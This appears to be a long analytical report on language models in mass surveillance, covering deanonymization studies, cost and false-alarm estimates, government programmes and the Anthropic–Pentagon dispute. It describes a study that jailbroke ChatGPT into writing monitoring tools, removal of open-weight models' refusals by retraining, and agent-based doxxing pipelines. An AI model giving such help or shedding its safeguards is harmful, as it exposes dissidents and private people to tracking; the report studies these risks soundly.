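Translation between widely spoken languages is now mostly reliable. One sign is that *North Small Translate* (2026), a technical report on a translation model, describes a common test called WMT24++ as mostly "solved" by the top systems, although the 2026 version of the test is harder. The model's developers used another language model to mark the translations because older automatic scores no longer matched human judgements well.

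For rare languages, language models are more useful to an eavesdropper than to the people who speak them. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that translates from 1,600 languages. By the paper's measure, the system raised the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well from about 200 to more than 400. The paper also reports that models often understand a rare language but can't write it properly. That is a problem for someone who wants a website in their own language, but it matters much less to an intelligence agency, which mainly needs translations into its own.

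These results may still overstate how well the system would translate informal private chats. The training text available for rare languages is disproportionately formal and religious, and the team tested almost 1,600 of them with passages from the Bible.

Once the text is readable, an official might ask a model to label each message by topic or to mark the ones that mention a strike. Awobade and colleagues used Gemini 3 to label African-language transcripts with topics such as health, finance and farming, then had people check a sample. Precision, the share of the model's labels that were right, was 42%, and recall, the share of relevant transcripts that it found, was 70%. In Kinyarwanda, precision was only 35%. Working out whether a speaker means to break the law is presumably harder than working out whether a conversation is about farming.

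Slang also causes models trouble, but it gives less protection than someone trying to hide their meaning might hope. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) used 1,024 English sentences containing queer slang and asked models to define the terms. The models did worse than people, but showing them the whole sentence helped. In the answers the researchers checked by hand, it eliminated the completely wrong definitions. An agency that has collected an entire conversation can supply far more context than one sentence.

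Some people change their wording on purpose. Chinese customers, for example, may write "newspaper eat" in an online review when they mean "not tasty". *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested how well several models spot such coded language. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught most of it but raised more false alarms, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision, and no model was best on every measure. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) compared models with six fixed lists of drug terms. The researchers also put made-up slang into tweets about opioids to see if a model could work out the meaning from context, which a word list can't do.

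Swapping one word for another protects a message much less against a language model than it did against keyword scanning. But a code that two people agree on in person can still work. If "the cake is ready" appears in an otherwise normal chat about a birthday, nothing in the text indicates that the phrase is code.

### Summaries and questions to the archive

Summaries are harder to score than transcripts, because a good summary depends on what the reader wants to know. One practical test is whether a summary keeps enough detail to tell one person from another. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran such a test as part of a larger study, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They split the comments of thousands of Reddit users into two periods a year apart. Gemini 3 Pro listed the most important details from each user's comments in each period, and software compared the lists.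 For about 80% of users, their own later list was among the 15 closest matches to their earlier one, out of 10,000.

The summaries therefore kept a lot of personal information. The test provides little evidence of whether they described people's plans or moods correctly, and it did not count details the model had made up. Schneier conceded in 2023 that the tools missed important things and got others wrong, but pointed out that human listeners do too. That is true, but a model that consistently misreads something repeats the error across the whole population, while a tired analyst makes mistakes in one case at a time.

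Schneier expected the largest change to come from stored conversations. Officials could ask who had discussed a topic in the past month, or who was planning to attend a protest. They could map an organisation by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing whom those people instruct. They could identify a person's confidants by checking whom they tell secrets to. Because the messages would already be stored, officials could do all this with conversations from before they took an interest in the person.

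A language model can't reread billions of messages every time someone asks a question, so such systems usually search first. Software converts each message or summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It converts the question in the same way and retrieves the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. The language model reads only those texts and writes an answer.

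The search is the weak point, because the model can't analyze anything the search fails to retrieve. Lermen and colleagues measured this by trying to identify which of 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, belonged to a given person. With the threshold set so that 90% of the matches were right, embeddings alone found 26% of the correct accounts. Having language models read the 100 closest candidates raised that to 54%. The task gets harder as the archive grows. In a separate comparison, the share of correct accounts found fell from 68% with 1,000 accounts to 55% with 89,000.

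That question had a definite answer that the researchers could check. "Who is unhappy with the governor?" might have 200,000 answers, and an official who received 50,000 names could not easily tell how many were missing.

### The price of reading everyone

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the token. Take a country of 50 million people who each send 40 messages a day, with an average of 20 tokens per message:

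50 million × 40 × 20 = 40 billion tokens a day

The cost depends directly on the price per token. The prices below are illustrative round numbers, not any company's actual rates. Ten cents per million tokens represents a small, cheap model, and $10 represents an expensive one.

| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $800 | $292,000 | 0.6 cents |
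| $0.10 | $4,000 | $1.46 million | 3 cents |
| $1 | $40,000 | $14.6 million | 29 cents |
| $10 | $400,000 | $146 million | $2.92 |

These figures cover only the messages, not the model's instructions or its output. Suppose the software sends each person's messages in one daily batch with 200 tokens of instructions, and the model returns a 50-token note. If writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, the daily bill at the ten-cent price rises from $4,000 to $6,000. If the model also rereads the previous six days of messages for context, the bill reaches $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year, which is more than seven times the simple estimate but still cheap for a government.

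Human readers would cost far more. The country sends two billion messages a day. At five seconds each, reading them would take almost 2.8 million hours, so it would need about 350,000 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. That is nearly four times the Stasi's full-time staff. If each reader earned $20,000 a year, wages alone would come to almost $7 billion, or about $139 per inhabitant. Even the higher estimate for the model, which includes a week of context, is only 22 cents per inhabitant.

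The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, since no sensible agency would have had people read everything. It would have sampled messages or followed known suspects. The model's low price matters because the agency no longer has to choose whom to leave out. It can also search old messages for something new. At ten cents per million tokens, asking a new question about every message the country sent in the past year costs about $1.5 million.

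The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting and storing the messages and of transcribing voice calls. A government could avoid both sending its citizens' messages to a company and following the company's rules by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but it would then have to pay for chips, electricity and engineers. Even with these expenses, the total would probably still be far less than 350,000 salaries. The estimate also assumes that the government already has the messages in readable form.

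Closer analysis costs much more than a quick read, so an agency would probably use a cheap model on everybody and a better one on a few. Lermen and colleagues did this on a small scale, using a fast model to pick the most likely match from a shortlist and a stronger model to check it. If an agency flagged 1% of the population each day and spent $1 examining each person, that would cost $500,000 a day, far more than reading everyone's messages. The agency would therefore still have to limit how many people it examined closely, even though a machine could read everyone's messages first.

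### Working out who someone is

Models can also infer things that people never state, as Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats one of their examples, in which someone complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, grumbles about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Hook turns are a peculiarity of Melbourne's roads, 34D is a bra size, and the series came out in 1990, so the writer is probably a woman in Melbourne, aged 45 to 50.

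Lermen and colleagues, like Staab's team before them, think that models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the main change is the lower cost. Some evidence suggests that models now also do better than people. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on inferring 12 private attributes from invented social media profiles with text and pictures. The models were faster and more accurate than the human participants, though invented profiles may contain clearer clues than real ones.

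Naming a person is harder than guessing their age. It is also difficult to study, because researchers need people whose identity they know but the model doesn't. Lermen and colleagues started with 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web and tried to name the person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

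For larger numbers they built a process with four stages:

1. A model extracts useful details from each person's posts, such as jobs, places, interests and habits of writing.
2. Software compares embeddings of these details to find likely matches.
3. Stronger models read the best candidates and either choose one or decline to answer.
4. The system assigns a confidence score, so that its operator can decide how sure it must be before naming anyone.

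They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against the 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found the right account for 45% of the profiles. An older statistical method, which the team adapted for comparison, found 0.1%.

The system is much more likely to identify people who have written more. In another experiment, it had to match users across Reddit communities using only their opinions about films. It found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both communities and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of its matches correct. A government that holds years of someone's private messages has much more text to work with.

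Hacker News users who link to their own LinkedIn pages are not trying very hard to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may overstate how many people an attacker could find in practice. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better to real cases, which seems reasonable but is hard to check for people who are hiding.

For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) collected public information about 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then had a model write a fictional interview with each person that hinted at their identity. The five best of 15 set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those five used models that anyone can download, so companies can't fully prevent this use by blocking such requests on their own services.

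The usual precautions offered little protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that the models had identified. At least one model still succeeded on 85% of them. Telling the models to respect privacy cut accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model then withheld the name, its search had already turned up the right person, so whoever runs the system could look at the search results.

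The models had more trouble finding the right person than recognising them. When the target appeared anywhere in the search results, the models named them correctly more than 88% of the time. These experiments may underestimate what a state could do, because it could search tax files or a population register as well as the public web.

Identification from other kinds of data has improved too. In the 2000s Netflix released film ratings without users' names for a competition, and researchers linked some of them to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated this with AI agents. In the version with the fewest clues, the agents identified 79% of people, compared with 56% for a classical matching method.

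An investigator can also start with a name. Chen and colleagues gave an AI agent a person's name and workplace or university, and it assembled a profile from public sources. More than 90% of the facts were correct, and each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. At that price, profiling all 50 million people in the earlier example would cost less than $150 million, though many of them would have left fewer public traces than the people in the study.

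A government that intercepts phone messages often knows whose phone it is, so it may not need these techniques to identify the sender. They matter more for anonymous accounts, borrowed phones and people mentioned in passing. They would let an agency link a named person's private chats to the anonymous blog where they criticise the police.

### False alarms

Suppose that in the same country one person in 100,000 is a real target, such as someone planning a terrorist attack. That makes 500 people. A model reads everybody's messages, catches 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

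| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| Everyone else | 499,995 | 49,499,505 | 49,999,500 |

The model flags about 500,000 people, and only 495 of them are targets. About one flag in 1,000 is right, even though the model seems to be 99% accurate. This happens because innocent people outnumber targets so heavily that 1% of them is a far larger group than 99% of the targets. In general:

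**share of flags that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)**

Here p is the share of people who are targets, c is the share of targets the model catches, and f is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. For half the flags in this example to be right, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

If checking one flag takes an officer one day, a counter-terrorism agency would need about 2,300 officers working for a year to check them all. The 495 real suspects would be mixed in with the false alarms. The assumed accuracy is also generous compared with the 42% precision and 70% recall that Awobade and colleagues found for simple topics. And because attacks are rare, the agency would have few real examples to test its model on.

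The agency could demand more confidence before flagging anyone, but it would then miss more targets. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, their account-matching system could still find about 9% of those matches while being right 90% of the time. If terrorists were that easy to detect, the agency would get a short and useful list.

The estimate is uncertain, however. By the formula above, a system with those results could wrongly name only about one unmatched person in a million, but the experiment included 5,000 unmatched people, too few to measure such a low rate. Even if the system made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as three in 5,000, and then fewer than 2% of its matches would be right.

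A second check could also help. If another model cleared 99% of the innocent people already flagged and kept nearly all the targets, about 5,000 false flags would remain, and roughly one flag in 11 would be right. But this works only if the two models make different mistakes, and both may well misclassify the same joke about blowing up the office as a threat.

Starting with a known suspect works better. Suppose an agency checks only 1,000 contacts of people it has already caught, and ten of those contacts are involved. The same model would flag about ten real targets and ten innocent people, so about half of its flags would be right. This fits the earlier evidence that bulk data is more useful for following leads than for discovering unknown attackers. It also means that reading everyone's messages is less useful for catching terrorists than its low price suggests.

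A government that wants to frighten its critics has an easier task than one searching for 500 terrorists, partly because critics are more common, so false alarms make up a smaller share of the flags. Suppose one person in 20 criticises the president in private messages. With the same error rates, the model would flag 2,475,000 critics and 475,000 other people, so about 84% of the flags would be right.

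The consequences of a mistake also differ. A police force that investigates an innocent man wastes its own time and may have to explain itself in court. A government that automatically sends him a warning or rejects his passport application loses almost nothing, and he bears the consequences. The government also doesn't have to act on every flag. It could pick a few hundred people from the top of the list and make sure everyone else heard about it.

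People who think they are being watched also censor themselves. Schneier says in the Malwarebytes interview that researchers, including the legal scholar Jon Penney, have studied this effect, and he thinks it does lasting harm. He argues that same-sex marriage became legal in the United States only because people had been able to have gay relationships in private while these were still illegal. If the authorities had discovered everyone at once, attitudes might never have changed.

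Even a repressive government needs some accuracy. If it punished people at random, keeping quiet would not protect them, so they might as well say what they thought. Random punishment would also anger the government's supporters. But a filter far too crude for a terrorism investigation can easily be accurate enough to deter dissent. In the example, a critic has a 99% chance of being flagged and a loyal citizen has a 1% chance, which gives people a strong reason to keep quiet.

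## 2024 to 2026: government use and the limits set by AI companies

The clearest public case of a government using language models on intercepted messages comes from Israel. There is good evidence that agencies in the United States, Britain and China use AI and collect communications, but much less evidence that they have used AI to analyze the communications they collect.

### Israel

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence. In 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the *Guardian*, reported that the unit was building a large language model from Palestinians' conversations. The training text totaled 100 billion words of Arabic, part of it from surveillance of the occupied territories. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that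 the project existed. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, had described it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024.

The unit wanted a system that could answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, a co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, said that an officer could use such a system to find out whether two people had ever met. Schneier had predicted something close to this in 2023. Some of Goshen's employees had worked on the unit's model as army reservists. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had started using it.

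The unit already used smaller language models to transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and sort it. Two of the sources said the army uses them to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. One source described a model that looks for words suggesting "troublemaking". The technology may also have a political use, since an intelligence source said it let him track human rights activists.

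Commanders who knew no Arabic used to depend on the unit's language centres. They can now read translated intercepts themselves and choose people to arrest from growing lists. The sources said this had significantly increased arrests, but they gave no figures, and arrests in the West Bank would probably have risen after October 2023 anyway because of the war.

The Israeli sources thought the models' accuracy mattered less than the number of arrests they made possible. The army can hold Palestinians for six months at a time without charge, on evidence it does not disclose, and several sources said a vague suspicion is often enough. Even a crude filter is therefore useful to the army. The army did not answer specific questions, but said it used such tools in a "rigorous process led by professionals" to make its intelligence as accurate as possible.

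The messages were probably not end-to-end encrypted. The Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, which carries the *Guardian*'s version of the story, describes the material as telephone conversations and text messages. Anyone with access to the phone network can listen to ordinary mobile calls and read SMS messages. The inference is strong for the calls but less certain for the text messages, some of which could have come from chat apps on phones that the army had hacked or seized.

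The intercepted calls also made the unit better at reading later ones. Sayedoff explained that existing models could process formal Arabic but not the dialects people speak, and there is little spoken Arabic online to train on. A call in which someone says they are waiting outside a school has no intelligence value, but a security source called such calls "gold" for training. Access to calls and the ability to read them are therefore less separate than the formula in the first section suggests. A state that can collect millions of readable calls in a language that existing models process poorly can use them to build a model that processes it well. If Palestinians had made those calls with end-to-end encryption, the unit would have lost much of its training material as well as the intelligence.

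*Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported in August 2025 that the unit had stored a vast collection of everyday Palestinian mobile phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft opened what it called an "urgent" external inquiry. In September it disabled some of the storage and AI services that the unit used, but the *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

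Cloud companies normally encrypt the data they store, but this doesn't protect the people in the recordings, because the customer can still read its own archive. The reports establish that the unit stored the calls, but not that a language model has gone through all of them.

### The United States

In early 2025 the US government reportedly began using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts under a programme called "Catch and Revoke". It aimed to find visa holders whom officials regarded as supporters of Hamas and cancel their visas. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study published in November 2026 by the British campaign group Privacy International, cites the programme as an example of growing data collection for immigration policing. The evidence comes from press reports, which do not make clear what kind of model the government used or how much a person checked before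 officials revoked a visa.

The programme reportedly examined social media accounts, not intercepted private messages, so encryption was no obstacle to it. It still shows why automated reading matters to people who have never sent a secret message. A consular officer could always have looked up one student's posts, but looking up every student's would have taken a large staff.

American intelligence agencies are also buying more computing power for AI. Privacy International cites a May 2026 *New York Times* report on spending on chips and data centres. This spending is evidence of capacity but only weak evidence of how the chips are used, because the same chips can analyse satellite pictures or write software.

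In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the Defense Department and other national security agencies used the company's model, Claude, extensively, including for "intelligence analysis". He did not say whether this involved intercepted communications. The CIA also has a tool similar to ChatGPT, but according to +972 Magazine it analyses open-source information.

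More alarming accounts of American surveillance are partly conjecture. Ball describes what he calls a near-future hypothetical, in which federal agents use purchased data to identify protesters and send hundreds of AI-run accounts into their private chat groups. He argues that the technology exists and that an administration could at least claim the law allows it.

### Britain

Privacy International investigated how British intelligence agencies use AI and concluded that they can probably use it to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets. The group hedges its findings with words such as "appear" and "likely", and acknowledges that it had to infer them from leaked documents, vague procurement requests and public statements.

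The firmest evidence of government use comes from the then heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who wrote in 2024 that their agencies used AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation" and to help find key information in large amounts of data. This comes close to official confirmation that AI processes intelligence material, but they did not say whose messages, if anyone's, the material contains.

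In 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's cloud division would host data for the British intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the government gave another £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology with security uses, which may include AI. +972 Magazine also reports that British agencies are developing their own language models.

Privacy International complains that the agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences", because the government exempts them from many of the rules it makes for others. This is somewhat too sweeping, since British agencies still need warrants to intercept messages, and their overseer's advisory panel has issued guidance on AI. But warrant rules mostly govern collection, and outsiders have almost no way to find out how agencies then use AI on what they collect.

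No public evidence shows whether British agencies have run language models on encrypted messages. Most internet traffic is now encrypted at least in transit, so an agency that taps a cable probably gets far more readable metadata than readable conversation.

### China

The best evidence about China comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and could see what its users typed. In February 2025 it banned accounts that it traced to China. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) recounts that the users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations and passed the results to Chinese authorities. They also used it to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests and to write sales material that described sending reports to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad.

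In this case, people used ChatGPT to help build a surveillance tool, but the case does not show that ChatGPT read a population's messages. Only OpenAI can check who was behind the accounts. Its investigators thought the tool ran on a version of Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. The tool searched social media posts, so its operators did not need to break any encryption.

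Some well-known Chinese systems are poor evidence about language models. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes a police platform in Xinjiang, the home region of most Uyghurs, that combines data from cameras, Wi-Fi and checkpoints and flags people as risky. The paper's sources for the platform date from 2019, before language models could do this kind of work. The platform shows that the Chinese state is willing to act on automated flags, but it is not an example of AI reading private conversations.

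China could probably do this at home, because WeChat, the country's main messaging app, lacks end-to-end encryption, so the authorities can demand readable messages from it. OpenAI's bans and the Xinjiang platform do not show whether the authorities now run language models over those chats.

No government is publicly known to have run a language model over end-to-end encrypted messages that it had collected in bulk. This is weak evidence that encryption limits mass analysis. The Israeli project became public largely because insiders talked, and another agency's success against encrypted messages could still be secret. Governments also had so much readable material that they had less reason to go after encrypted messages.

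### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

If governments can get readable messages, the company that supplies the language model might still refuse to let them use it to analyse a whole population. The company can prohibit this in the contract or train the model to refuse. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in 2026 tested both kinds of limit.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security work, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). The military had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

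In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told it to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, describes what followed. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept a similar term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. President Donald Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

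The law lets the department exclude suppliers on this ground to guard against dangers such as spying and sabotage. According to Anthropic, the government had never applied the label to an American company before.

Amodei (2026) gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But he thought that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that some of it was legal only because the law had not kept up with AI. His example was that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record might reveal little, but AI could assemble the records into a picture of anyone's life. His main objection to autonomous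 weapons was that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human.

The government's case was mainly about who should decide. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority and operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank sympathetic to the administration, argued that a company could decline the government's business but could not reasonably become embedded in military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

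There was also a practical worry that a commander might discover during a war that a supplier read its contract differently. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the government had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas.

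The government's argument is strongest on military operations, because voters can hold a president responsible for them but not a software company. It is weaker on domestic surveillance, because voters can't easily judge a secret programme. According to OpenAI, which was negotiating with the department at the same time, officials regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and were not planning to do it. If so, Anthropic's prohibition should have restricted the department very little. Anthropic and the department disagreed about who would interpret the prohibition, and about activities such as buying data in bulk, which the law may permit but Anthropic considered mass surveillance.

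Encrypted messaging would protect people from only part of what Amodei described, because location records and browsing histories from data brokers are mostly not messages. Anthropic's prohibition covered only surveillance of Americans, so the company remained free to help analyse foreigners' communications. A programme like Unit 8200's, aimed at a population abroad, might not have broken it.

On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because the department had used two different laws against it, and the suits produced opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying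 Claude* that the department could still choose another supplier. But the government could not order every federal agency to cut ties with Anthropic, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

The other case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the department's decision by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk that the law covers. It also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not to punish it for supporting AI regulation.

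On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. Morse based the prediction on three earlier cases in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive.

In September, before the courts had made a final decision on the label, department officials expected to move all classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic's refusal delayed the department by months at most, because other companies had comparable models to sell.

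### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract, which allows use "for all lawful purposes". The original text also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only in line with existing law, so it added little protection. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the phrase "private information" could be read to exclude data that the government had bought from brokers.

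After criticism, OpenAI and the department added stronger language on 2 March. The new clause bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it expressly covers purchased data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This exclusion may be the most important part of the deal for private messages, because the NSA is the agency that intercepts communications. But the two sides could remove it in a later contract.

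OpenAI argued that its agreement offered better protection than Anthropic's because it did not rely on contract terms alone. OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers and keeps control of its safety software, including classifiers, programs that check how people use the model. Some of its staff have security clearance and work with the government. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. The contract also refers to surveillance laws as they stood when it was signed, so a later change in the law would not loosen the contract's limits.

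These are real advantages over a promise that nobody checks. But they depend on OpenAI's staff seeing enough secret work to recognise mass surveillance, and on its managers then being willing to give up a government contract.

The word "intentionally" is another weak point. Tech Policy Press asks how the clause applies to Americans whose information turns up incidentally in a large dataset. Suppose an agency lawfully collects the messages of 10,000 foreigners, along with replies from their American relatives. If an analyst asks a model to summarise everything, it will summarise the Americans' messages too, although nobody intended to monitor them.

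Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objects that the US government has previously stretched the meaning of "legal" to cover sweeping surveillance. OpenAI's staff replied that the Pentagon had not asked for help with bulk data on Americans and that the agreement did not permit it. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which an appeals court later found unauthorised, supports the critics' caution. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thought the new wording fixed the problem, but he also wrote in posts quoted by TechRadar that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

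The military also wanted models that refuse less often. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in records that *The Intercept* obtained by suing the government. The request does not prove that OpenAI agreed to it, and the company says it does not supply the Pentagon with models whose safeguards it has switched off.

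Less is clear about the terms Google and xAI accepted. On 31 August the department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth's January instruction suggests that both companies accepted something like "any lawful use", but the inclusion of their models on the portal does not show what they agreed to on surveillance.

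### Whether ChatGPT refuses

A model's training affects everyone who uses it, not only the customers bound by a company's contract. Hussain's study, released in October 2026, tested how far that training stops people from getting help with surveillance.

The study used 110 requests in seven categories, including planning camera networks, tracking individuals, writing surveillance software and inferring private facts about people. Half were plain requests. The others were "jailbreaks", which disguise a request or give the model a false reason to comply, such as by presenting it as fiction or as an authorised security exercise. If ChatGPT refused a plain request, Hussain tried it again with a fixed jailbreak text in front. Hussain ran every test on the public ChatGPT website between March and May 2026, each in a new session without logging in, then read every answer and judged whether it gave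 substantive help.

| Type of request | Substantive help |
|---|---|
| Plain, first attempt | 33 of 55 (60%) |
| Plain, including second attempts | 41 of 55 (75%) |
| Jailbreak | 40 of 55 (73%) |

ChatGPT helped with 73 of the 110 requests on the first attempt. It helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12), such as designing a social credit system, and least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). It wrote a program that silently recorded a Telegram group's messages, mapped its members' connections and ranked the ten most influential accounts. It also wrote a network monitor that flagged employees' messages about forming a union, after a jailbreak presented the task as science fiction.

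Some refusals were partial. When asked about a government tool for suppressing protests, ChatGPT said it could not help identify or suppress dissidents, then described how such a system would combine camera footage, phone metadata and social media to find the organisers. Three of the jailbreak answers combined a refusal with working code for a narrower version of the request.

The 66% overall rate applies only to these 110 requests. Hussain designed the collection to show what kinds of help ChatGPT might give, adjusted it after trial runs and does not claim it is representative. Some requests also have ordinary uses, such as designing a large camera system. Each request normally ran once, and the website did not show which version of the model produced the answer. The scoring looks fairly reliable, since judgements from two other AI models matched Hussain's on 85% to 95% of the answers, depending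 on the model and its instructions.

Help with designing a surveillance system probably matters more to a small police force or a private company than to a large intelligence agency, which already employs engineers. An agency mostly needs a model to read the messages, and that is harder for a model to refuse because translating, summarising or labelling the topic of one message is an innocent task. The model would have reason to refuse if the same operator were doing this to ten million people, but it can't reliably tell that from a single message. An AI company might notice the pattern on its own servers if it looked for it.

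### Open-weight models

A government that does not want a supplier to monitor its use of a model or refuse its requests can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the company has published. Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model with some fairly simple software. The government can then use the model on its own computers, disconnected from the internet, without the company knowing.

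Most of the protections in OpenAI's contract then disappear. The company can't check requests with its own software or cut off a customer who breaks the rules. It might attach a licence that prohibits surveillance, but it would have to discover any violation and then persuade a court to enforce the licence against an intelligence agency. Withdrawing the model doesn't help either, because existing copies keep working.

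Refusals are also easy to remove. A model learns to refuse through training, and anyone with the weights can train it further. Researchers have repeatedly shown that training on a modest number of compliant answers can eliminate most of an open model's refusals while leaving its other abilities largely intact. This costs far less than building a model from scratch.

Open-weight models can weaken a supplier's limit even if they aren't the best available, because reading private messages is mostly transcribing, translating and sorting, and they only have to do that well enough. The speech models in the English call-centre test were downloadable, and so were some of the models that identified people in the *AgentDoxx* experiment. The Chinese monitoring tool is probably a real example. OpenAI banned the accounts used to debug the tool's code, but if the tool ran on Llama, as OpenAI's investigators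 believed, the bans did not stop it from working.

Unit 8200 built its own language model after OpenAI rejected its request for direct access to the model behind ChatGPT and refused to let it install that model on its offline system. The unit used intercepted conversations and reservists who had worked on language models at technology companies. The Israeli army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. A published model would have given the unit a starting point that already worked offline and that it could have trained on Palestinian dialects. +972 Magazine does not report whether the unit used one.

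Supplier limits can still cause delay. According to Sayedoff, his team made little progress at first, and the project advanced only after the war brought in experts from private companies. Governments that run their own models must also find chips and engineers, which a poor country may struggle to do. But a delay helps only if something else changes meanwhile, such as the law or the number of people who encrypt their messages. In 2017 Google began helping the Defense Department analyse drone footage under Project Maven, and after its employees protested, it let the contract end in 2019. The department continued the project without Google, which gives little reason to expect supplier limits to cause more than a delay.

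## 2024 to 2026: reaching messages despite encryption

End-to-end encryption doesn't hide metadata, and it doesn't protect the copies that people or their software make after a message arrives. A government that can't read encrypted traffic can seek the metadata or the copies instead. Some ways of doing this reach everyone who uses a service, while others require separate work for each person.

| Route | Reach | Main limit |
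|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Whole population | What the phone company or app records |
| Data from brokers | Whole population, with gaps | What apps collect and sell |
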